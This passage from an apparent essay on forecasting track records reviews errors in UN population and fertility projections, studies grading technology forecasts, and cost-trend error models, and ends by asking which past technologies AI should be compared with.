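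Many projections started from inaccurate population data. Keilman reports that the UN had to raise its figure for China by 100 million after the 1953 census, and that Nigeria's 1991 census found 88 million people when demographers expected 123 million. Even now, *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three current estimates of the world's fertility rate, from 2.2 to 2.29, and some estimates of replacement level fall within that range.

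The Council compared the forecasts with two simple rules: that each country's population would stay the same, or that it would keep growing at the rate of the previous five years. The National Research Council reports these average errors, ignoring whether they were too high or too low:

| Years ahead | Published forecasts | Same growth rate | Same population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
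| 10 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 17.4% |
| 15 | 9.4% | 9.4% | 24.4% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 14.5% | 30.6% |
| 30 | 17.2% | 22.6% | 41.0% |

The growth rule seems to beat the demographers for the first ten years, but the Council gave it corrected starting populations and growth rates that nobody knew at the time. After allowing for mistakes in the starting populations, the Council found that the published forecasts had about two-thirds as much error as the growth rule at 20 years. So the demographers had moderate skill, though much less than the 2.6 per cent suggests.

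### Too many children and too few old people

Keilman checked 12 sets of UN projections from 1951 to 1988 against what happened up to 1990. He compared births and deaths per person as well as the size of each age group, so that offsetting errors would show up. The table gives his average errors, converted to births and deaths per 1,000 people a year. A positive number means the UN expected too many births or deaths.

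| Region | Births | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Asia | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| Europe | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Soviet Union | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| Northern America | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Latin America | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Oceania | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| World | +2.0 | +2.2 |

The UN expected too many births almost everywhere. In Europe and the Americas, this was because it did not foresee the sharp fall in birth rates that began in the mid-1960s. Its forecasts of births in Africa look accurate, but its forecasts of age groups there were still wrong because the starting population figures were wrong. In the Soviet Union, it expected life expectancy to rise, but life expectancy had stalled and was falling for men. China is an exception within Asia, because from the mid-1970s the UN expected too few births there, by about 1.9 per 1,000 people.

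In Europe and Northern America, forecasts were least accurate for young children and the very old. The National Research Council found that UN projections 15 years ahead overestimated the number of children under five by 12 per cent and underestimated the number of people aged 80 or over by 12 per cent, while projections for people of working age were usually within 2 per cent. Keilman cites studies of industrial countries that found larger errors, including forecasts up to 30 per cent too high for young children. Based on those studies, he thought the older forecasts had been useful for 10 to 15 years at most.

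He did find that the UN had improved, partly because of better data. He also wrote in 1998 that there was no sign that developed countries would repeat the sharp fall in birth rates of the 1960s and 1970s, though he warned that official projections are "surprise-free" and that surprises happen. He was right for about ten years, but then fertility fell again, even in northern European countries where it had seemed stable. Finland's rate fell from almost 1.9 children per woman in 2010 to about 1.25 in 2024.

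### The floor that kept moving

For most of the twentieth century, forecasters assumed that fertility everywhere would settle at replacement level, about 2.1 children per woman, whether it started above or below that. In 1998 the UN partly dropped this assumption. According to the National Research Council, the UN now expected countries with fertility between 1.5 and 2.1 to settle at 1.9, and those below 1.5 to settle at 1.7, but it still expected every other country to stop at 2.1. The World Bank projected that all low-fertility countries would return to replacement level by 2030.

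A few years later, the UN stopped assuming that fertility in middle-income countries would not fall below 2.1 children per woman. C-Fam's *UN Begins to Consider that the “Population Explosion” is Over*, an article from a conservative advocacy group, reports that UN demographers expected 80 per cent of the world's people to live in countries with below-replacement fertility before 2050, and that they cut their projection of India's population in 2100 by 600 million. The 80 per cent forecast looks good so far, as the share had reached about 68 per cent by 2024, according to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026).

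| UN revision | Where fertility was supposed to end up |
|---|---|
| Before 1998 | About 2.1 in most countries |
| 1998 | 1.7 or 1.9 in low-fertility countries, 2.1 elsewhere |
| 2002 | About 1.85 in most countries |
| 2010 | Back towards 2.1 in the very long run |
| 2012 and later | A different level for each country |
| 2024 | World average of about 1.8 in 2100 |

The UN returned to 2.1 children per woman in 2010, when it introduced a new statistical model, but abandoned that figure two years later. Its 2024 revision, still the newest, projects that the world's population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. According to the UN, the projection for 2100 is 700 million lower than the one made a decade earlier.

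Expecting some rebound was reasonable, because women who postpone having children depress the fertility rate for a while even if they end up with just as many. If the average age at birth rises by $r$ years every year, the measured rate is roughly

$$\text{TFR} = C(1 - r)$$

where $C$ is the number of children women eventually have. With $C = 1.8$ and the average age rising by 0.2 years a year, the rate is 1.44. Once the delay stops growing, it goes back to 1.8. Something like this did happen in much of Europe, where fertility fell below 1.3 in the 1990s and rose in the following decade.

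Most of these recoveries did not last. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) looked at 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. Fertility later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5. More than half of the 55 are now at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006.

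Ciganda and colleagues also say the UN's model projected a rebound in fertility because its designers first estimated the recovery phase from 21 countries where fertility had already risen, 19 of them in Europe. Countries where fertility stayed low could not be in the sample, so it was selected on the outcome.

To see how much this mattered, Ciganda and colleagues refitted the UN's model with data up to 1995, 2000 and 2006 and forecast fertility in 144 populations for the next 15 years. They did the same with a neural network that used only each country's previous twelve years of fertility. The network's typical error was 8.4 per cent, against 9.0 per cent for the UN's model and 12.6 per cent for a simple trend. The gap between the first two is small and could be due to chance. But where fertility started below 1.5 births per woman, the UN's model was too high by 0.12 births in the last five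 years of the forecasts, while the network's errors over the whole period averaged close to zero. Where fertility was still at or above replacement, both models forecast a steeper fall than occurred, so the results don't support lowering all of the UN's forecasts.

### South Korea, China and Colombia

South Korea is the best example of how hard it is to predict where a fertility decline will stop. Its fertility rate was 1.24 in 2015. The national statistics office then issued four projections in seven years. The third column of the table gives the lowest rate in each projection after 2018. The first projection showed no further fall, so its entry is the rate for 2020.

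| Projection made in | Year | Forecast | Actual | Later recovery expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 1.24 | 0.84 | to 1.38 |
| 2019 | 2021 | 0.86 | 0.81 | to 1.27 by 2040 |
| 2021 | 2024 | 0.70 | 0.75 | to 1.21 by 2046 |
| 2023 | 2025 | 0.65 | 0.80 | to 1.08 by 2050 |

The first projection did not include the collapse in fertility. In each later projection, the office lowered both the minimum rate and the level to which fertility would recover, and by 2023 it was too pessimistic. Fertility had already reached its low that year, at 0.72 births per woman, which Space Daily's *In 2025, South Korea's fertility rate was just 0.8 births per woman* (2026) calls the lowest rate any country has recorded. The rate was back to 0.80 in 2025, when the average age of women giving birth was 33.8, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026).

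The rise has since sped up. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September* (2026) reports 218,896 births in the first nine months of 2026, 14.3 per cent more than a year earlier, and a third-quarter fertility rate of 0.9, still less than half of replacement. The government credits more marriages, warmer attitudes to having children and more people in their thirties. The last of these adds births without raising the fertility rate much, and September's marriages were down 11.7 per cent. Even so, the forecasters who expected a rebound were right. The projections of 2016 and 2019 had it start too early and from too high a level, while those of 2021 and 2023 had it start a year or two too late and from slightly too low a level.

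Statistical models did no better. In forecasts starting from 2006, the UN's model and a neural network both predicted that fertility would rise in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, but it fell in all four.

In 1998 the UN projected that China would have 1.48 billion people in 2050. Its 2024 revision projects about 1.26 billion. When the government let all couples have a second child from 2016, officials expected births to peak at more than 20 million a year. Births reached about 18 million in 2016, fell every year through 2023, and rose slightly in 2024. In 2025 China had only about 7.9 million births, and its population shrank for the fourth year in a row, as Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* notes. The officials seem to have assumed that the old policy was preventing many births that couples wanted, but by 2016 it was preventing few.

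Colombia matters more for the world total, because it is the sort of country where forecasters in 1998 still expected fertility to stop falling at 2.1. Its rate is now 1.06, according to figures from the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde quoted in Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*. That is half the expected floor and well below the American rate. Some of the error is in estimates of current fertility. The UN's 2024 revision put Colombia's rate for that year at about 1.6, while the country's own birth registrations implied about 1.1. Late registrations may close a little of the gap. Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* adds that Bogotá, Mexico City and Santiago all have lower fertility than Tokyo.

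Forecasters now disagree more about world population than they did in 2000. Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect it to peak at 9 billion in 2056, about thirty years earlier than the UN expects, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). The forecast by Ciganda and colleagues falls between the two. Of 130 countries and territories, 44 had fertility below 1.5 in 2023. Using their network, Ciganda and colleagues project that 58 will be below that level in 2038, while the UN projects 42. The past record favours the lower forecasts for countries where fertility is already low, but South Korea's last two years are a reason for caution.

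### Contraception, schooling and smartphones

Fertility is harder to forecast because demographers disagree about why it falls. Modern contraception clearly helped people have the number of children they wanted. But it can't be the whole cause, because the National Research Council dates most of the decline in Europe and Northern America to between 1880 and 1930, decades before the pill. It also can't explain much of South Korea's fall from 1.24 to 0.72 births per woman, since contraception was already easy to get there.

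Schooling is a better-supported explanation. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *demographic winter is coming* describes a model by Fernández-Villaverde in which parents choose between having more children and paying for more education for each one, and fertility falls as schooling rises. The model fits the long decline well. But Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes his later finding, with Norrick, that the recent fall has been concentrated among poorer and less educated women, and in low- and middle-income countries. If women's own schooling were driving the recent fall, fertility should have fallen most among the women who got more of it. The cost of educating children could still be part of the reason, if poorer parents now feel they have to pay it too.

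The case for smartphones rests mainly on timing. Fernández-Villaverde dates the acceleration in the fertility decline to around 2014, when smartphones were spreading quickly. People who spend more time on screens may also meet fewer partners. But many other things changed in those years. South Korea's fertility rate had already fallen to about 1.1 by 2005, before the first iPhone, and it has risen since 2023 even though people there have kept their phones. *8/10/26* (Sawyer, 2026) reposts passages in which Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that phones speed up the change more than they cause it, and that it is too early to judge between phones, housing costs and changing social norms. That seems about right on present evidence.

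They suggest the cause is "modernity itself", by which they mean a society of large organisations and formal qualifications that makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They reached this explanation largely by elimination and call it speculative. They also argue that it takes very little to move a generation from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3, but that drop means 50 fewer children for every 100 women, for example if half of them have one child fewer, which is a large change in how people live. The modernity explanation is also hard to test, because it applies everywhere and gives no date or level for any one country.

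The lack of an agreed cause may matter less for forecasting than it seems. The neural network used no data on schools, phones or contraception, yet it was about as accurate as the UN's model.

### Onset, speed, depth and consequences

Demographers were usually right that fertility would decline, but they were sometimes late to accept it in a particular country. The National Research Council notes that some people argued in the 1950s that South Korea's high fertility would resist change, and others said the same of Bangladesh in the 1970s. These timing errors were less common than errors about what followed the decline.

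The speed of the decline was harder to forecast. According to the National Research Council, the UN used to pick a year for each country to reach replacement level, and that year determined how fast the country's forecast fertility fell. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, find that later declines have been much faster than earlier ones, so a forecaster who relied on Europe's history would have predicted too slow a decline. The Council suggests that speed was also underestimated because demographers tend to think habits change as one generation replaces another. In industrial countries, fertility mostly rose or fell among women of all ages at once, and a change of that kind can be over in a few years.

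Forecasters erred more systematically about how far fertility would fall. The Council found that 20-year forecasts were too high by an average of 0.27 children per woman when fertility started above 2.5, and by 0.39 when it started below 2.5, although it then had less room to fall. For decades, these forecasters overestimated the saturation level, at which fertility would stop falling.

Forecasts of the consequences had mixed success. Demographers correctly expected populations to age, but they expected too little ageing, as their errors for children and the very old show. Part of this error came from misjudging how long people would live, rather than how many would be born. Keynes's forecast of a shrinking British population and Ehrlich's forecast of mass starvation were much larger failures, and both men were reasoning about society from a population trend.

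Demographers had official counts, decades of practice and only three main quantities to predict. They still could not foresee turning points or the level at which a trend would stop, and they underestimated their uncertainty. The UN publishes high and low projections around its main one, without saying how likely the actual figure is to fall between them. The National Research Council checked nine rounds of these projections and found that the range for the world's population contained the actual figure 70 per cent of the time. The ranges for the seven major regions contained it less than 20 per cent of the time in forecasts only five years ahead, and about 40 per cent of the time in forecasts of 20 years or more.

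## What studies of many technology forecasts found

Several researchers have collected and checked dozens or hundreds of forecasts, which gives a better idea of how forecasts usually turn out than three famous cases can. Some report success rates below 10 per cent and others above 75, and much of that gap comes from how they graded the forecasts. They agree more about which kinds of forecast tend to succeed.

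### How often forecasts came true

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared what Americans predicted in those years with what followed. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were in the process of coming true, a generous standard because a prediction can stay "in process" indefinitely. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Similarly, internet forecasters described online shopping decades early, but almost none foresaw the boom in parcels.

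The best-known list of forecasts to be evaluated this way comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener. They listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had eight judges from industry and universities independently rate each forecast as 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true), 2 (a good prediction that had come true), 3 ("not yet"), 4 (wrong) or 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating was 2 or better. The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives came near the bottom.

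Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each of the hundred innovations on their main list was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these opinions. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought 90 to 95 had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, or about 17 to 83 per cent likely. Anything on the main list should therefore have seemed more than 83 per cent likely. This inference is a little strict, since the two groups are loosely described and could overlap. But even if "very likely" meant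 only 65 per cent, they should have got about 65 right.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked about 300 forecasts that gave a date, in work for the US Defense Department. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, then enlarged the sample to 1,055 checked forecasts from 300 documents, according to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry.

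*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, used the same rule. It covered 761 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, taken from 16 documents by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome. Mullins's team could check 435 of them, and 152, or 35 per cent, succeeded. Forecasts about demography succeeded most often, at 41 per cent, and those about the economy least often, at 18 per cent. The rate for technology was 37 per cent.

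Military forecasts did far better. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts' accuracy from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average grade was 0.76.

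| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890 to 1940 | It had happened or was in process | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Eight judges rated it good on average | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 with dates | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, ten or more years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
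| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | A working system existed somewhere | 76% |

The last row is so much higher partly because the question was easier. Kott and Perconti gave full marks if anyone in the world had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use, even if it hadn't been bought in quantity. By that standard, the videotex forecasts of the early 1980s would have scored well, because the systems worked and lacked only customers. The list also includes forecasts both for and against laser weapons and electromagnetic guns, so some of those were bound to be right.

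### How much depends on the grader

Graders can disagree widely about the same forecasts. Peter Diamandis, an admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, credited him with 86 per cent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". The software engineer Dan Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and put its accuracy at 7 per cent.

Luu tested the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, a reasonable sample because someone else drew up the list. All of them did badly. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, and the best of those with enough clear predictions, Patrick Dixon, scored 10 per cent. For comparison, Luu added some people who had predicted well, including the programmer Steve Yegge at 50 per cent and the economist Bryan Caplan at 100 per cent. Luu chose them from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. Caplan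 also got his perfect record mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, which is a good way to win bets but not to find out which new technologies are coming.

Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted thoughtful people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI and who were not famous merely for having been right. Clarke meets the last criterion less well, because his early proposal for communications satellites is part of his fame. The research firm Arb spent about eight weeks finding and grading hundreds of predictions from the three men's non-fiction, according to Karnofsky's newsletter, Cold Takes. Arb gave 2 points for a clearly correct prediction, 1 for a near miss or an ambiguous case, and 0 for a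 clearly wrong one. Karnofsky concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Luu, who thinks the record of futurists is bad overall, presents *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* as a rebuttal.

A small test suggests that Arb's scores are only moderately reproducible. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, using nearly the same scale. The model and Arb's graders gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions they had both graded. While adjusting the model's instructions, Spicer found that it was generally harsher than Arb. Ten predictions are too few to measure the disagreement well, but different scores on three out of ten could change a success rate substantially.

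Better procedures reduce the problem without removing it. Mullins had a senior analyst review every verdict and wrote standard definitions for vague words, but 41 per cent of her forecasts still needed moderate or heavy interpretation. One forecast from 1964 predicted that the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Her researchers assumed they had misunderstood it, because the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Kott and Perconti collected between four and ten opinions on each forecast and settled disagreements themselves, usually in favour of the prevailing view. On two other measures they report, 81 per cent of the forecasts were at least half true and 89 per cent pointed to an active and promising field of research. The 89 per cent means very little, since a forecaster could achieve it by reading a list of current research programmes.

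Most of these studies also lack a baseline. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely Kahn and Wiener's innovations were, so we can't tell whether the 45 per cent is impressive or poor. Mullins did calculate a baseline, by imagining someone who picks a date at random from the next 36 years for an event that falls at random within a 59-year span. The guess would land within the 30 per cent limits 21 per cent of the time. Muehlhauser has doubts about such comparisons, and one reason to share them is that the imaginary events always happen. Many real forecasts concern things that never happen, and a randomly guessed date would be wrong for all of those.

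Mullins also reports that every forecasting method beat guessing, but her test could only detect whether a method was significantly worse than guessing. Forecasts by expert panels succeeded 17 per cent of the time, below the 21 per cent baseline, but passed the test because the shortfall could have been due to chance. Her figures do support the claim for trend analysis, models and scenarios, which succeeded between 31 and 49 per cent of the time in the same comparison.

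All these grades cover only what people forecast. A panel that predicted ten minor gadgets correctly and missed the smartphone would get full marks. Kott and Perconti suggest that this gap limits their study far more than the difficulties of grading, and they consider failing to foresee a technology as serious as predicting one that never comes. Jeffrey Funk's *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the yearly lists of breakthrough technologies in MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Few of the technologies listed in the early 2000s had grown into large markets by the mid-2010s, and the lists left out several that had, such as smartphones and cloud computing.

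### Early, late or never

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. According to figures that Kott and Perconti quote from the study, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts succeeded both at one to five years ahead and at six to ten years, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. Mullins found no decline among long-range forecasts. Their success rate was 34 per cent at ten years, 33 per cent at 11 to 20 years, and 36 per cent beyond 20 years.

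The 30 per cent rule helps to explain her flat result. A ten-year forecast can be off by three years and still count as a success, and a thirty-year forecast can be off by nine. If errors grow in proportion to the horizon, the rule gives the same success rate at every horizon, even though longer forecasts miss by many more years.

Both teams used the same rule, so the rule doesn't explain why one found 14 per cent and the other 35. The mix of subjects doesn't explain it either, since the technology forecasts in the second study did as well as the rest. The choice of documents may matter more. Open Philanthropy picked the second study's documents partly for analytical rigour, and 34 of the 65 forecasts in two NASA reports succeeded. But forecasts in the other documents succeeded 32 per cent of the time, so much of the gap remains unexplained. A forecaster who wants a single base rate for long-range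 technology forecasts has no good reason to prefer either number.

Both teams also report that dates were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins's result may understate how often forecasts were too early, because she could measure an error in years only for the 236 of 423 forecasts in her main analysis whose events had happened. The other 187 had not come true at any date. She had also excluded 12 forecasts because their events came more than 23 years late.

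Of the 58 expert forecasts, nearly all of which came from a Delphi survey that RAND published in 1964, 39 had not come true. The other 19 came true on average six years earlier than the experts expected, so counting only those makes the experts look too cautious. A fair summary is that they expected some events too late and were badly wrong about many more. Some of the unfulfilled forecasts in the wider sample concern quantities such as economic growth, for which "too early" means little. For inventions, though, leaving out the forecasts that never came true makes the errors look more evenly split between too early and too late than they were.

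TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, has better results, though for dates that were easier to forecast. It forecasts when a technology will reach 30 per cent adoption in industrial countries. Its yearly checks found that forecasts made ten years ahead were typically off by "+3/-1 years", which could mean between one year early and three years late, or the reverse. TechCast's own experts apparently judged when a technology had reached 30 per cent, so they may have been generous to their forecasts.

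### Experts against trends

Among the American forecasters Wise studied, general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and knowledge of the particular field was unrelated to it. He concluded that one expert, or non-expert, seemed to predict about as well as another.

Fye and colleagues found instead that forecasts by experts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while forecasts from numerical data were better on dates. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that numerical data are best for predicting when. This did not hold up in the later sample, where only a third of the events forecast by experts had happened at all, against two-thirds of those forecast from numerical trends.

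| Method in the long-range sample | Forecasts | Happened at some date | Happened near the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trend analysis | 78 | 67% | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 69% | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 50% | 31% |
| Expert panels | 58 | 33% | 17% |

Trend forecasts may have done better in Mullins's figures because of the documents they came from rather than the method. All the qualitative trend forecasts came from one NASA report, and almost all the expert ones came from the RAND survey. NASA was forecasting space technology that it would help to build, while RAND's panels were guessing about automation, immunisation and weather control. Another Delphi survey, on mental health care, did much better. In 1981 its participants predicted that nine developments would happen within thirty years and nine would not, and 13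 of the 18 predictions were right. Coin flips would get at least 13 right about 5 per cent of the time.

The best evidence that expertise can improve forecasts over decades comes from politics. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock's team asked specialists and well-informed generalists how likely it was that particular countries would become nuclear powers and particular borders would move within 5, 10 and 25 years. Such changes are rare but not too rare, so the researchers thought forecasters would have a reasonable chance of predicting them. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts that were still years from coming due when Tetlock published his first results.

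Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell with time on both topics, and it fell faster on borders. In a later reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and his colleagues call the result on nuclear weapons a surprise. They also acknowledge that the study had few participants, a crude test of who counted as an expert, a flawed probability scale, and a rushed schedule.

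The researchers tested how much the result depended on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger. If there had been a nuclear war, it would have disappeared. Forecasters can be scored only on what actually happened, and when events are this rare, one different outcome can change which forecasters look more accurate.

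Long horizons also require some arithmetic that people often get wrong. If an event has probability $f$ each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ years is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

A 1 per cent yearly risk compounds to 63 per cent over a century. Tetlock and colleagues note that some people add the yearly risks and get 100 per cent, while others in effect average them and get 1 per cent. People more often guess too low, so a forecaster can judge next year's risk sensibly and still greatly underestimate the risk over the next 25 years.

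### Error bars for a cost trend

Expert forecasts seldom come with a tested margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how to attach one to a simple trend. Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, as computer chips did under Moore's law, so the logarithm of the cost falls in a roughly straight line. If $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$, they assume that

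$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_t$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. A shock is permanent in this model. After a bad year, the cost continues from its new, higher level and does not return to the old line. The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is $y_t + \mu\tau$, and the variance of its error is roughly

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

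where $m$ is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks piling up. The second comes from having measured the trend imperfectly, and it grows faster because a small mistake in the slope matters more the further one extends the line.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies from past dates, using the six years of data before each date. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because good and bad years come in runs, so they added a correction for that.

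Their worked case is the solar panel. In 2013 panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity, the cost had been falling by about 10 per cent a year, $K$ was 0.15, and there were 33 past yearly changes to use. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the middle forecast is

$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 17} \approx 0.15$$

or 15 cents a watt. The formula gives a variance of 0.58, and the correction raises it to about 1.07, so the standard deviation is 1.03. Because these are logarithms, one standard deviation means multiplying or dividing by $e^{1.03}$, or 2.8. The model therefore gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the 2030 price will be between 5 and 42 cents, and a 5 per cent chance that it will be no lower than in 2013. Chinese factories were already selling panels for about 10 cents a watt in 2024, so the middle forecast looks too high, but the price is well inside the error bars.

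The method makes its uncertainty explicit, which few of the expert forecasts did, but its tested error bars are probably somewhat too narrow for a new technology that merely looks promising. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their full history. One was nuclear power, which had become more expensive, and a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to drop it. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was also some sign that costs fell more slowly than predicted. Expert judgment was no more reliable for nuclear power, since experts underestimated its future cost in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades.

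Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, because manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses past data to compare forecasts based on this law with forecasts based on time alone. The two usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so taking production into account did little to improve accuracy.

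### Whether steady trends made computing easy to forecast

Forecasts about computing and related technologies were the most accurate in three of these studies. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) found that about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with no more than 50 per cent in any of their other eight fields. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others but could not explain why. Kott and Perconti gave forecasts about sensing, communication and electronic warfare an average score of 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65.

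Albright thinks steady trends are the reason. By 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, and anyone who expected this to continue could work out what would become affordable. The cost data support him, though computing costs did not fall at a steady rate. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved quickly also had larger random shocks. The cost of a transistor fell by about 40 per cent a year, with shocks more than 50 per cent larger than those for solar panels. For a forecast 20 years ahead, their formula gives a typical error of a factor of six for transistors and a factor of three for solar panels.

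The faster decline in cost more than makes up for this when the question is about a date. The cost of transistors fell to a sixth in less than four years, so a forecast that was wrong by a factor of six was only about four years out. Solar panels took about eleven years to fall to a third of their cost, so an error of only a factor of three would put a forecast about eleven years out. Someone predicting in 1967 whether computers would be cheap enough for ordinary businesses by 2000 could have been badly wrong about the price and still have given the right answer.

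But part of computing's advantage may have come from easy questions. "Pervasive business use of computers" was a safe prediction in 1967, when large companies were already buying them, and its wording left open how many businesses would use them and for what. Hibernation for months was a much bolder prediction. Since nobody recorded how likely each forecast seemed at the time, the 80 per cent could reflect better forecasting, safer forecasts or both. The military study has a similar problem, because a new sensor or radio can be counted as working much sooner than a laser meant to destroy aircraft.

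A good trend helps a forecaster little once he goes beyond it, as Kurzweil's record shows. He relied on the growth of computing more than almost anyone, and Luu blames most of his failed forecasts on this. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the rate was not accelerating. Even within computing, he expected ever faster growth when chip engineers knew that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

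A better test of Albright's explanation would look at industries outside computing that also had steady trends. Several plastics and industrial chemicals in the cost data became cheaper almost as regularly as chips did, though much more slowly. If old forecasts about those industries also turned out well, the steady trends would explain the accuracy. Futurists wrote very few forecasts about materials such as polyethylene, so nobody has been able to check.

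## Which past changes AI should be compared with

AI is a kind of computing, but many forecasts about it concern its effects on society, so they can be compared with past forecasts of computing or of technology's effects. About 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication came true, but Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects did worse than predictions of the technology itself. Anyone judging a forecast that AI will empty London's offices by 2040 has to decide which record to rely on.

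### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many reference classes with different base rates, and the data alone don't show which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In an example from the Victorian logician John Venn, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be true, but an English person with tuberculosis couldn't tell from either one whether to go.

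The invalid in Venn's example could look for records of other English patients who had gone to Madeira. AI forecasters have to choose among looser comparisons, because a class that matches AI in every important respect contains only AI.

### Phones, search and social media

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) puts AI in a series with the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. People adopted each of these faster than the one before, and AI gained hundreds of millions of users within a few years. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from May 2026, also argues for comparing AI with smartphones, search engines and social media, because they took off in years rather than decades.

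If AI belongs in this class, most people will be using it within about fifteen years, and it will change how they spend their days more than it changes national income. American productivity grew slowly in the 2010s, when most adults got a smartphone.

The reference class includes only technologies that succeeded, but a forecaster in 1980 would also have included videotex, which failed. Comparing speeds of adoption also makes AI look more exceptional than it is, because someone who wanted to use the internet in 1995 usually had to buy a computer and a modem, while most people who tried a chatbot in 2023 already owned everything they needed. A fairer comparison would be with other free websites and apps, many of which also spread very quickly.

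### Electricity and "normal" technology

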